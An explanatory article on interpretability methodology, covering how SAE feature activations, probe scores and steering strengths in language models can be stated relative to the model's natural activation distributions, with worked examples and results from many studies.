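# Measuring feature strength, steering and probe firing against a model's natural activations

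## What are activations, features, probes and steering, and what is a natural distribution?

Interpretability research studies how a neural network arrives at its output by examining the numbers inside it. In large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, researchers look for internal patterns that correspond to a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or a bug in a program. They also alter those patterns while the model runs to see how its text changes. Papers report both kinds of work with numbers, such as a feature firing at 6 or steering at strength 8. These numbers mean little unless the reader knows how large the same quantity gets when the model processes ordinary text.

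### Activations and the residual stream

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It passes the tokens through a stack of layers, and after each layer it has a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. Geometrically, an activation is an arrow in a space with one dimension per number, ranging from a few hundred dimensions in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

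Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose layers work on one running vector per token, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described the stream as the sum of the token's embedding (the vector the model looks up before any layer runs) and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear map, computes an output, and adds it back to the stream.

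The individual numbers in an activation therefore have no special meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. So researchers mostly study directions in activation space. Their working assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, is that a model represents a concept as a direction, and that an activation extending further along that direction expresses more of the concept.

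Two measurements follow. The norm of an activation h, written ‖h‖, is its length: the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The projection of h onto a direction v of length 1 is how far h extends along v, as a single number:

p = v · h = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + v₃h₃ + …

If an activation has norm 100 and its projection onto v is 10, the part perpendicular to v has norm √(100² − 10²) ≈ 99.5. So a concept can be clearly present and still account for very little of the activation's length.

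### SAE features, probes and steering vectors

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that breaks activations into parts. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic. The first half of an SAE, the encoder, computes one number for each feature i from the activation x:

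fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a vector and bᵢ a constant, both learned, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of learned vectors dᵢ, plus a constant vector b:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Training minimises the squared difference between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero on any given token. The largest SAE in Templeton and colleagues' work had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. One feature was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it. The reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the features failed to capture up to 35%.

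A linear probe is simpler, and it starts from a property that the researcher has chosen beforehand. The researcher collects activations for texts where the answer is known and fits a vector w and a constant b so that

score = w · h + b

predicts it. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, fitted probes that predict the latitude and longitude of a city named in the prompt, and these worked on all 17 models they tested. They also repeat a standard warning: a probe may decode a variable that the model itself never uses.

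Finding out what the model uses requires an intervention, usually with a steering vector. This vector is commonly computed as a difference of means. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) illustrate the method with code safety, where one runs a set of safe prompts and a set of malicious ones through the model, averages the activations at one layer within each set, and subtracts one average from the other.

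s = μ₊ − μ₋

Dividing s by its norm gives a direction v of length 1. Many papers skip this division, so the length of s becomes a hidden part of the steering strength.

### Adding, clamping and removing

Most interventions are one of three edits to the activation h, which the researcher makes during the run and before the next layer reads the stream. The simplest is to add a fixed amount α of the direction:

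h′ = h + αv

Every edited token moves by the same distance, wherever it started. Clamping instead fixes where the token ends up. To set the projection to a chosen value c, one adds exactly the missing amount:

h′ = h + (c − v · h)v

A looser version changes the activation only when the projection passes a limit. For SAE features, Templeton and colleagues split the activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the leftover error, changed one feature's value from fᵢ to c in the reconstruction, and added the error back unchanged. The other terms cancel, leaving h′ = h + (c − fᵢ)dᵢ. The value c can be negative, which the encoder could never produce.

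The last edit removes a direction altogether. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) gives the formula for this, under the name directional ablation:

h′ = h − (v · h)v

Removal is clamping with c = 0, so it assumes that a projection of zero means the concept is absent. This assumption is easy to overlook, and the geometry does not guarantee it.

### Why raw numbers carry no meaning by themselves

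Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, measured the mean norm of the residual stream at the middle layer of four models of similar size. The last column shows how large an added vector of length 8 would be relative to that norm in each model.

| Model | Mean norm at the middle layer | A length of 8, as a share of the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 85% |
| Mistral-7B | 10.4 | 77% |
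| Qwen2.5-7B | 267.1 | 3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 403.3 | 2% |

Adding a steering vector of the same length can be a large change in Llama and a small one in Gemma. Most transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each layer processes it, so the next layer responds to the size of a change relative to everything else in the stream.

*Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) took a raw dose that had steered Qwen3-8B and applied it to Gemma-3-4B, where it changed 13 of 1,624 answers. A random direction changed 12. The dose was only 0.02 times the typical difference between groups of clinical concepts in Gemma. A dose of 0.55 times that difference changed 118 answers, so the first result doesn't show that Gemma resists steering.

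Raw units can also help create a spurious trend. Wu and colleagues steered Qwen3 models of increasing size with unscaled vectors and a fixed coefficient, and steerability seemed to emerge with scale. But the raw vector's length varied from 12% to 27% of the activation norm across models, with no clear relation to model size. The trend also depended on the outcome measure and on the fixed layer and strength, and correcting any one of these removed it.

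Norms also change inside a single model because, as *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains, the stream is a running sum. If every sublayer (a layer usually has two) adds an output of length c, and these outputs are at right angles to one another, then by Pythagoras the stream has length c√n after n sublayers, which is 2c after four and 8c after sixty-four. Outputs that partly line up make it grow faster. *LayerRoPE* (Srivastava and Kanan, 2026) describes growth of several orders of magnitude between the embedding and the final layers as common. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) measured much less over the layers it analysed, a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 4.4 in Qwen3-8B and only 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B. Because growth varies this much, there is no general correction for depth, and one has to measure the norm for the model and layer in use. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*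 (2026) concludes that one fixed strength would be negligible at one site and overwhelming at another.

Norm growth isn't inevitable in transformers. The Beam model keeps the norm of the residual stream roughly constant by dividing the stream by √n as it goes, so future models may not show this growth at all.

Within one layer, activation norms are similar enough for their average to be useful. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) compared norms across 5,918 question-and-answer pairs in eight models and found that, from the fourth layer on, the standard deviation was never more than about 15% of the mean. However, it measured only the final tokens of short texts. Srivastava and Kanan cite earlier work on "massive activations", single values more than 3,000 times the mean, and a few of those in a sample could distort the average.

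An SAE feature's activation also depends on how its scale is split between the encoder and decoder. For example, a feature might have an activation of 6 and a decoder vector of length 1. If we divide its encoder vector and constant by ten and multiply its decoder vector by ten, the activation becomes 0.6 and the decoder vector's length becomes 10. Their product is still 6 and the reconstruction is identical, but a reader who sees only the activation would conclude that the feature fires ten times more weakly. Training can even favour the version with the smaller activation, because a penalty on fᵢ alone falls tenfold without reducing accuracy.

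Templeton and colleagues adopted two conventions against this. They rescaled all activations beforehand so that the average squared norm equalled the number of dimensions; in a model with 4,096 dimensions, a typical norm would then be 64. And they multiplied each feature's activation by the norm of its decoder vector, both in the training penalty and in what they report, so "feature activation" in their paper means fᵢ‖dᵢ‖. Shrinking one factor and enlarging the other no longer changes anything. (A probe's score is just as elastic. Double w and b, and every score doubles while the ranking of texts stays put.)

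Other SAEs follow other conventions. In *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Presa and de Oliveira (2026) found decoder norms of exactly 1 in Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2, and norms from 0.87 to 2.14 among the features they used from Llama Scope, its counterpart for Llama 3.1. They needed steering coefficients of 8 to 14 in Llama and 200 to 1,200 in Gemma, and they attribute the gap mainly to the decoder norms. Decoder norms cannot be the main cause, because they differ by a factor of about two at most and the steering formula divides by them anyway. A difference in residual stream norms is a far better explanation. Bhandari and Wade report these norms for the same two models at nearly the same layers. The coefficients are roughly 0.9 to 1.5 times the norm in Llama and 0.5 to 3 times the norm in Gemma, so most of the apparent 75- to 100-fold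 gap disappears.

### The natural distribution

A norm gives a sense of scale, but it does not tell anyone how far activations usually reach along one particular direction. For that, a researcher picks a collection of text, the reference set, and runs the model on it without any intervention, recording the projection onto v for every token at the chosen layer. The spread of those values is the natural distribution for v. (What belongs in the reference set is a real dispute, and different choices give different numbers.)

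The standard deviation and quantiles are two common ways to summarize a distribution. The standard deviation measures the typical distance from the mean. A quantile, or percentile, is the value below which a given share of the distribution falls. For example, 99% of tokens have values below the 99th percentile.

In this invented example, the average norm at the layer is 100, and the projections onto a direction v are as follows.

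| Invented example: projections onto v | Value | Standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 3 | n/a |
| 99th percentile | 10 | 2.7 |
| 99.9th percentile | 14 | 4.0 |
| Maximum | 19 | 5.7 |

Projections this small are expected when the norm is 100. In 4,096 dimensions, a vector of length 100 pointing in a random direction would typically have a projection of about 100/√4,096 ≈ 1.6 onto v. So an edit can be small relative to the norm but large relative to the natural spread of projections onto v. Adding 8 units along v changes the activation by only 8% of its length, but it moves an average token's projection from 2 to 10, a level that only one token in a hundred exceeds naturally.

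The effect also depends on the type of edit and the token's starting value. Adding 8 to a token already at 10 brings it to 18, close to the highest value in the reference set. Clamping to 10 sets both tokens to 10. Removing the direction sets both to 0, which is slightly below average in this example and therefore not a neutral value.

The same number of standard deviations above the mean can correspond to very different quantiles in different distributions. In the example, 14 is both four standard deviations above the mean and the 99.9th percentile, so one token in a thousand exceeds it. If the projections followed a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation, the 99.9th percentile would be about 11.3, and only about one token in 30,000 would exceed 14. The example has more tokens above 14 because its upper tail is heavy. The distribution of an SAE feature is even more lopsided,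 since its value is zero on most tokens.

A natural range is the span between two stated quantiles, such as the 0.1st and 99.9th percentiles. A divergent representation is an activation that an intervention has pushed outside the natural distribution. Some papers already check for this. *Rule vs.Consequence* (2026), a study of moral reasoning in language models, reports that 94.2% of the individual coordinates of its steered activations stayed within three standard deviations of the unsteered mean, and takes this as confirmation that the steering remained in-distribution. This is weak confirmation, because on a bell curve 99.7% would fall inside those limits, so the share outside is about twenty times what one would expect. Checking individual coordinates can also miss a change spread over thousands of them, which can be small in each one and extreme along the steering direction.

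The check has the right form because it compares an intervention with what the model does without one. The question is whether interpretability claims in general should take that form. When researchers write that a feature fired strongly, that they steered a model at strength 8, or that a probe detected something, should they state the number by its place in a natural distribution, for example as a quantile, instead of in whatever units their experiment used?

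## What does it mean to say that a feature fired strongly?

A statement such as "the Golden Gate Bridge feature fired strongly" combines a name with a measurement of the feature's activation. The name is somebody's interpretation, usually based on the few passages where the feature was most active. Its accuracy can depend on the strength of the activation, because a name can be right for a feature's strongest activations and wrong for most of the rest.

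### How features get their names

To name a feature, researchers run the model over a large collection of text, rank the passages by how active the feature was, and look for what the top ones have in common. Templeton and colleagues show examples from the top 20 passages for each feature they discuss, and treat these as the feature's most extreme examples. Since a feature is inactive on nearly all text, they think its activity is what needs explaining.

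Nobody can name millions of features by hand, so a second language model usually does it. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, an earlier Anthropic study of a one-layer model, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) gave Claude 2 up to 49 examples per feature. Ten came from the strongest activations, two from each of twelve weaker ranges, and five from random text, while another ten showed the feature's top tokens in other contexts. Claude wrote an explanation of the feature and then used it to predict the feature's activations on new text. The score was the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

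Bricken and colleagues included the weaker ranges because their earlier work had relied too much on top examples. Many neurons that seem to track one concept in their top examples respond to a mix of concepts at weaker activations. Their feature for Arabic script shows how much activation strength can matter, and it is convenient to test because software can recognize Arabic characters without judging what a text is about. Arabic made up 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, but the share ranged from 25% where the feature was barely active to 98% where its activation exceeded 5.

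Arabic script accounted for only 0.13% of the training tokens, so a 25% chance of Arabic at a faint activation is nearly 200 times the usual rate. A weak activation can therefore be good evidence for a concept even if the concept is absent three times out of four.

### The specificity test and the Golden Gate Bridge

Software cannot recognize most concepts as easily as it recognizes an alphabet, so Templeton and colleagues used a language model as the judge. They took roughly 1,000 activations for each of four features, whose names were the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, popular tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. Claude 3 Opus graded each one on Templeton and colleagues' scale from 0, where the feature is irrelevant to the whole context, to 3, where it cleanly identifies the text. They then plotted the grades against activation level. Where activation was strong, the text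 matched the name. As activation weakened, the match got worse. (They had picked features with straightforward interpretations, so a typical feature may do worse.)

They offer several explanations for the decline:

- The model may use activation strength to represent its confidence that the concept is present.
- The feature may respond strongly to central examples and weakly to related ones. The bridge feature was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks, and the transit feature on instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts.
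- The SAE may have separated the concepts imperfectly.
- Other features that are not at right angles to this one may interfere with it.
- The name may be slightly wrong in a way that shows mainly at weak activations.

The meaning of a weak activation depends on which explanation is right. If strength represents confidence, a weak activation means "possibly the bridge". If strength represents relatedness, it means "something like the bridge". If the activation comes from interference, it may mean nothing. The test cannot separate these cases because it only measures how well the text fits the name.

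Templeton and colleagues are not very worried about weak activations, which they expect to carry little meaning. They have found that rounding small values to zero can improve specificity without making the reconstruction much worse. They also argue that the largest activations affect the model's behavior most. Bricken and colleagues could make a strong case for this in their one-layer model, where a feature's effect on the output is nearly proportional to its activation. They concede that the argument isn't conclusive for deeper models.

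A 2024 forum post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, draws a much less favorable conclusion from the same graph. It argues that at its median activation, the Golden Gate Bridge feature is "irrelevant" to the bridge by Claude's grading, and that the name fits fewer than 10% of the feature's activations, a figure estimated by eye. The post compares the name to calling water "the drowning liquid". It also warns about using such features for monitoring. An operator who shut down an AI whenever its "code error" feature fired too much would get too many false alarms, and a higher threshold would miss some real errors.

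The rarity of the bridge in text could explain much of that low share. Suppose the bridge comes up on one token in 100,000 and the feature fires on one in 10,000. Then at most 10% of the firings can be about the bridge, however reliably the feature detects it. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) reports a similar pattern for neurons in image models. Its descriptions fitted the top 0.1% of images well, but images from the top 1% and 5% were often only slightly related. The paper describes this as somewhat expected, because the image collection had few examples of each higher-level concept. Descriptions of simple concepts, such as colors, fitted the lower-ranked images better. Even if rarity explains the low share, the operator still has to deal with the false alarms.

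One reply to the post agreed that top examples shouldn't define a feature but objected to counting every activation equally, because removing small activations harms the model's predictions less than removing large ones. The commenter proposed adding up the activations that concern the bridge and dividing by the sum of all the feature's activations. The two methods can give very different results. Suppose a feature fires 100 times, with ten firings of strength 20 that concern the bridge and 90 of strength 1 that don't. The feature's name then fits 10% of its firings by count but 69% by magnitude (200 out of 290). Bricken and colleagues had already weighted their Arabic feature this way and found that most of its total activation came from Arabic text.

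The commenter still thought that weak activations matter. Other computations may rely on them, so removing the "code error" feature could damage unrelated abilities. A concept such as deception might exist only as a combination of weak activations in features with other names. Another suggestion in the same discussion was to hide every activation below about half of the feature's maximum. That would make the names more accurate for the activations still shown, but it would hide the weak ones that the commenter was worried about.

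### Equal intervals and equal quantiles

How well a name seems to fit also depends on how the researcher picks the examples. Both Anthropic papers divide the range from zero to the maximum activation into intervals of equal width and sample from each. A researcher could instead sort the activations and divide them into groups of equal size, such as deciles.

A hypothetical feature that fires on one token in 10,000 would fire 10,000 times in a reference set of 100 million tokens. If the strengths of these firings follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, small values are common, and the number of firings above a given strength halves with each additional 0.69 of activation. The strongest of the 10,000 firings would typically have a strength of about 9.8.

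| Group, out of ten | Equal intervals: activation | Equal intervals: share of firings | Equal quantiles: activation | Equal quantiles: share of firings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0 to 0.98 | 62% | 0 to 0.11 | 10% |
| Fifth | 3.9 to 4.9 | 1.2% | 0.51 to 0.69 | 10% |
| Ninth | 7.8 to 8.8 | 0.02% | 1.6 to 2.3 | 10% |
| Highest | 8.8 to 9.8 | 0.01% | 2.3 to 9.8 | 10% |

Equal intervals show how the feature's meaning changes with strength, but they give a misleading picture of a typical firing, because half of the examples shown come from the 0.7% of firings above 4.9. Equal quantiles show typical firings but put everything above 2.3 into one group, where a reader may never see the extreme cases. The forum post suggests an easy way to make equal intervals less misleading, which is to print each interval's share of activations beside it.

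The same distribution limits the argument from magnitude, because a large effect per firing doesn't guarantee a large share of the total. Each strong firing counts for more, but strong firings are so rare that those above 4.9 supply only about 4% of the feature's total activation. The top decile supplies 33%. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured effects directly in image models and similarly found that the highest activation range accounted for only a very small percentage of a neuron's causal effect. They also found that high activations did not reliably predict which inputs would cause lower ones. Neurons are much less sparse than SAE features, so the result may not fully carry over.

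Interpretability scores also depend on how activations are sampled. In Bricken and colleagues' study, an annotator who did not know whether each unit was a feature or a neuron graded 412 activation intervals. The median score was 12 out of 14 for feature intervals and 0 for neuron intervals. But the study used eleven intervals of equal width, so the lowest, where most firings probably fall, counts no more than the highest. The median of 12 is therefore the score for a typical interval, and a typical firing could score much lower.

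Bricken and colleagues also tried weighting each example in their automated scoring by how often that level of activation occurs. Since their features fire on roughly one token in a thousand to one in a million, nearly all the weight went to text where the feature was inactive. An explanation could then score well by almost always predicting zero, while a small rate of false positives ruined its score.

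Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, measured how the choice of examples affects the explanations given to features. They had Llama 3.1 70B write explanations for more than 500 features, then asked a language model to use each explanation to tell passages that activate the feature from passages that don't. They tested each feature on 100 activating passages, ten from each decile, and 100 non-activating ones. With explanations written from top examples, the model rejected more of the non-activating passages but missed more of the activating ones, and its accuracy fell faster toward the lower deciles. Explanations written from all deciles covered more of the range but were sometimes too broad to be informative. A test that used only top examples would not have shown this trade-off.

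Later work suggests the same, mostly through individual cases. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows a feature whose maximum activations concern nuclear weapons, while those between 1.58 and 2.02 seem to concern international conflict in general. Another feature responds most strongly to the Space Shuttle, and more weakly to "shuttle" in a text unrelated to space and to "enterprise" where it means the aircraft carrier. *From What to How* (2025) compared features of CLIP, a model that links images with text. Features with higher top-five activations tended to be more interpretable, and interpretability correlated less strongly with average activation or firing rate. But the study judged interpretability from each feature's 20 most activating images, so it cannot show how a feature's meaning changes at weaker activations.

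Papers in 2026 still differed in which activation strengths they drew examples from. *DECODE* (2026) draws five examples from each of four quantiles of activation strength. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) combines up to ten top examples with five from each quartile of the nonzero activations. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) writes its explanations from only the ten highest-activating sentences. Two features whose names sound equally certain may therefore have been checked quite differently.

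### Coffee and coffins

A feature can also activate strongly on text that its name doesn't describe. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce Templeton and colleagues' results on Llama 3.1 8B with the public Llama Scope SAEs. One feature in layer 18 was named "mentions of coffee and related terms". They wrote sentences for each of the four grades of relevance to coffee, from 0 (quantum fluctuations) to 3 (a creamy cappuccino), and both the maximum activation and the average nonzero activation rose with each grade.

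Ronge and colleagues replicated the pattern on a small scale, but they started from texts and measured how active the feature was, whereas Templeton and colleagues started from activations and checked how often the text fitted the feature's name. A feature can be active on the texts Ronge and colleagues chose and still fire mostly on something else.

Another feature, in layer 29, was named "references to coffee" but responded to the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about a funeral, the model used words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". A feature named for exposure to hazards or influential experiences was strongly active on mentions of a camera's exposure setting. No activation threshold would fix such names. Coffee is presumably far more common than coffins in ordinary text, so examples from any activation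 level could suggest the wrong concept.

Ronge and colleagues also compared five coffee-related features in layer 18. For each feature, they chose ten terms that suited its name, such as "WiFi" for café culture, and they divided every activation by the feature's maximum to make the features comparable. The matching feature was the most active in only two of the five sets of terms. They present all these cases as examples and do not claim they are representative.

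### Quantiles over all tokens and over firing tokens

It is not obvious when a feature should count as active. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* requires a maximum activation above 0.1 in one model and above 100 in another, because their activations differ so much in scale. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) records only presence or absence by default, on the grounds that nobody yet understands well what the magnitude means. This cautious choice counts the faintest firing as much as the strongest, even though a feature's name is least reliable when it fires faintly.

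Quantiles avoid the difference in scale but raise a new question, which is whether to include the zeros. If a feature fires on a share r of all tokens, the two versions are related by

share of all tokens above a value = r × share of firing tokens above it

For the invented feature, r is 1 in 10,000.

| Activation | Percentile among firing tokens | Percentile among all tokens | Tokens above it |
|---|---|---|---|
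| Just above 0 | 0th | 99.99th | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.69 | 50th | 99.995th | 1 in 20,000 |
| 2.3 | 90th | 99.999th | 1 in 100,000 |
| 4.6 | 99th | 99.9999th | 1 in 1,000,000 |

An activation "above the 99th percentile" must exceed 4.6 if the percentile is taken over firing tokens, but only zero if it is taken over all tokens, in which case even the faintest firing qualifies. The percentile over all tokens measures how rare the activation is in ordinary text. The percentile over firing tokens measures how strong it is for this feature, which is closer to what "fired strongly" usually means. A reader who knows r can convert one percentile into the other.

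One rule in *ConceptGuard* (2025), a filter against prompts that try to get around a model's safety training, counts a feature's activation as high when it exceeds the feature's 90th, 95th or 99th percentile. If the percentiles include tokens where the activation is zero, all three thresholds are zero for any feature that fires on fewer than 1% of tokens. Another rule sets the threshold at the mean plus some number of standard deviations. Over all tokens, the invented feature has a mean of 0.0001 and a standard deviation of about 0.014, so a threshold three standard deviations above the mean would be roughly 0.04, and 96% of firings would count as high.

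For very common features, a firing's percentile among all tokens is close to its percentile among the tokens where the feature is active. Ronge and colleagues list six features that are active on more than 90% of tokens. One of them, whose name refers to climate change, is active on 96.67%, so learning that it fired gives almost no information. Its median firing is at about the 52nd percentile of all tokens.

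Another option is to pool activations across features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) counts a feature as active when it exceeds the median of all positive activations in the whole SAE. Using one threshold for every feature is simple, but a feature whose activations are always small might never pass it. The threshold compares a feature with the others in the SAE, so it gives little information about whether the feature is strong relative to its own usual activations.

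In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) set a separate threshold for each feature because whether a feature fired on a token depended on the other tokens in the batch. His BatchTopK SAEs processed many tokens together, kept the largest values across the batch (64 per token on average) and set the rest to zero. Levinson ran 5 million tokens through the SAE and chose each feature's threshold so that the feature exceeded it about as often as it had fired under the batch rule. A feature then counted as firing whenever its value, before any values were set to zero, exceeded its threshold, regardless of the other tokens in the batch.

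Each of these thresholds is in effect a quantile over all tokens. The SAE had 20,480 features, with an average of 64 active per token, so the average feature fired on one token in 320, which puts its threshold near the 99.7th percentile. Such a threshold makes firing reproducible, but it does not show that the concept begins at that point, because the average firing rate follows from the choice of 64. Rare features also provide little data. In 5 million tokens, a feature that fires on one token in 10,000 would fire about 500 times, and one that fires on one token in a million would fire only about five times.

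### Percent of maximum

Many papers describe an activation as a percentage of the feature's maximum. Templeton and colleagues also use this unit when they clamp features. The percentage is easy to compute and removes the arbitrary scale of the SAE. But the maximum is only the largest value anyone has found so far, and a longer search tends to find a larger one. The example below shows how this changes the percentage for an activation of 5 in the invented feature.

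| Tokens searched | Firings | Typical maximum | 5 as a share of the maximum | Percentile among firing tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1,000 | 7.5 | 67% | 99.3rd |
| 100 million | 10,000 | 9.8 | 51% | 99.3rd |
| 1 billion | 100,000 | 12.1 | 41% | 99.3rd |

The activation and its rank among the feature's firings have not changed. A rule that hides activations below half the maximum would show this one after the first two searches and hide it after the third. Quantiles become more stable as the data grows, although extreme quantiles also need a lot of data. With only 1,000 firings, the top ten determine the 99th percentile.

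The kind of text searched matters as well as the amount. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of one web collection through an SAE with 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, and 15% of the features never fired. When they used text closer to the SAE's training data, 1% never fired. If a feature never fires in the search, its strength can't be expressed as a percentage of its maximum. Templeton and colleagues take their maximum over the SAE's training data, which other researchers cannot search.

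A single unusual token can also set a feature's maximum. Ronge and colleagues found features whose listed maximum occurs only on the special token that starts every text. These peaks can be orders of magnitude higher than any activation in normal text. A feature for monetary values, for example, reached 156 on that token. If it never exceeded 5 on ordinary words, its strongest activation on words about money would be at most about 3% of its maximum.

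Quantiles have the same problem if the markers stay in the data. Paulo and colleagues collected activations in stretches of 256 tokens, each beginning with the marker. Suppose a feature fires on every marker and on one ordinary token in 10,000. About 39 of every 40 firings would be on markers, so the feature's median firing would measure its response to the start of a text instead of to the text's content. Paulo and colleagues discarded the marker's activations when they wrote explanations for Gemma's features, because they had learned that the SAEs were trained without the marker.

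## In what units do papers state steering strength, and how do they convert?

Steering strength is a multiple of some length, and papers differ in which length they use. In the earlier invented example, activations have an average norm of 100, and their projections onto a direction v have a standard deviation of 3. A strength of 8 adds 8 units along v if it multiplies a vector of length 1, 24 if it multiplies the standard deviation, and 800 if it multiplies the average norm. Several papers write the strength as α, whichever length it multiplies.

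The table lists the main conventions. In its formulas, v has length 1, and s is an unrescaled difference of means. N is the average norm at the layer, σ is the standard deviation of the natural projections onto v, and C is the typical distance between the averages of several classes of text. For an SAE feature, f is the current value, M is the largest activation found, and d is the decoder vector. The symbol q is the projection at a chosen percentile.

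| Unit | Activation after the edit | What stays the same when the model or direction changes |
|---|---|---|
| Raw coefficient | h + αv | The length of the edit in the model's own units |
| Multiple of the difference of means | h + λs | Its size relative to the gap between two groups of texts |
| Share of the layer's average norm | h + αNv | Its size relative to a typical activation |
| Share of each token's norm | h + α‖h‖v | Its size relative to that token's activation |
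| Multiple of the maximum activation | h + (kM − f)d | The feature's final value relative to its strongest known activation |
| Share of the natural contrast | h + ρCv | The edit's size relative to the typical gap among a set of classes |
| Standard deviations | h + zσv | Its size relative to the natural spread along v |
| Percentile | h + (q − v·h)v | The rank of the final projection among natural ones |

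### Raw coefficients and multiples of the steering vector

A raw coefficient is the easiest strength to report because it requires no measurement of the model. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* used raw coefficients to steer eleven Qwen and Gemma models as they sorted hospital discharge notes into 17 disease categories, answering with a letter. It added a direction of length 1 for the correct category, multiplied by 1, 3, 10, 30 or 100, to every layer, one layer at a time. It picked the best layer and strength on half of the notes and measured the effect on the other half.

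The best strength ranged from 3 to 100 across the five Qwen models and was 100, the largest value in the sweep, for all six Gemma models. Steering raised the probability of the correct letter by 0.04 to 0.07 in four of the Qwen models and by at most 0.02 in the Gemma models. The fifth Qwen model gave the same letter for almost every note, so its result is hard to interpret. The smaller gain in Gemma could mean that the directions matter less there, or only that the sweep stopped too early. The paper describes the response on every model as an inverted U, rising with strength and then falling, but the sweep ended before any fall at the layers it selected for Gemma.

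Stating steering strength as a multiple of the difference of means at least ties it to a difference measured in the model's activations. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered Llama 2 7B Chat toward 36 behaviors, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. Each vector came from 250 multiple-choice questions. Braun ran the model on each question twice, once with the answer that matches the behavior and once with the other answer, and averaged the differences between the two activations. The default multiplier was 1, which adds the full average difference.

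Braun also describes a scale along the line through the two average activations, with the average for non-matching answers at −1 and the average for matching answers at +1. Adding the vector once moves any activation up by 2. An activation at −1 therefore lands at the matching average, but one that starts at +1 lands at +3, so a multiplier of 1 doesn't guarantee a natural result.

The multiplier also leaves out how much activations vary around their group's average. If they typically lie about 1 from that average and the two averages are 8 apart, adding the vector once moves an activation across a wide gap that contains almost no natural activations. If they typically lie about 8 from the average, the same step is within normal variation.

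### Shares of the norm

Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, scaled a direction of length 1 by a multiple of the layer's mean activation norm, so that coefficients would be comparable across layers. Without steering, Qwen2.5-3B respected the user's wish in 65% of 60 messages from people who had made something and wanted recognition for it, and offered unrequested feedback in the rest. Steering at half the mean norm raised the share to 82%, and steering at the full mean norm to 98%. At 1.5 times the mean norm, the replies lost coherence.

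Adding a steering vector as long as the activation, at right angles to it, is a big edit. It turns the activation by 45 degrees and makes it 41% longer. A vector 0.4 times as long as the activation turns it by about 22 degrees, and one 0.1 times as long turns it by about 6. The best argument for stating strength as a share of the activation's norm is that, for vectors at right angles to the activation, the angle depends only on that share. The next layer, which usually rescales its input, therefore receives a comparable change of direction in any model.

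*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* goes a step further and multiplies by the norm of each token's own activation:

h′ = h + α‖h‖v

The paper tries values of α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and states that α has the same meaning at every layer and in every model. A given α always produces an edit of the same relative length, but how unusual that edit is depends on its direction, because activations can vary a lot along one direction and hardly at all along another.

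The two kinds of share agree for a token of average norm and differ for the rest. With α = 0.4 and an average norm of 100, the layer-wide version adds a vector of norm 40 to every token, while the per-token version adds one of norm 32 to a token of norm 80 and one of norm 48 to a token of norm 120. These differences are minor for most tokens, but under the per-token version a token with a massive activation could receive an edit many times larger than its neighbors receive. Under the layer-wide version, a few such tokens can raise the average norm and so enlarge the edit to every other token.

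Some steering methods have no coefficient that fits either formula. Among the methods the same paper compares, Angular Steering rotates activations within a fixed plane, so its strength is an angle. Two others move the activation part of the way toward a transformed version of itself, so their strength is a fraction. These methods can still be compared with adding a vector by measuring how far each moves the activation. If the part of an activation that lies in the plane has length r, rotating it by an angle θ moves the activation by 2r·sin(θ/2). With r = 10, a 180-degree rotation moves it by 20, which is a smaller edit than adding a vector with 40% of the activation's norm if that norm is above 50.

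### Multiples of a feature's maximum

The best-known strengths in this unit come from Templeton and colleagues. They clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum activation, and Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. When they clamped the transit infrastructure feature to five times its maximum, the model mentioned a bridge where it otherwise would not have. The features were inactive in these contexts, so clamping added the full clamped value.

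Stating strength as a multiple of the feature's maximum activation makes it clear when steering pushes the feature far above any value in the data. However, the maximum grows as researchers search more text, so for the invented feature "ten times the maximum" would mean 75 after 10 million tokens and 121 after a billion.

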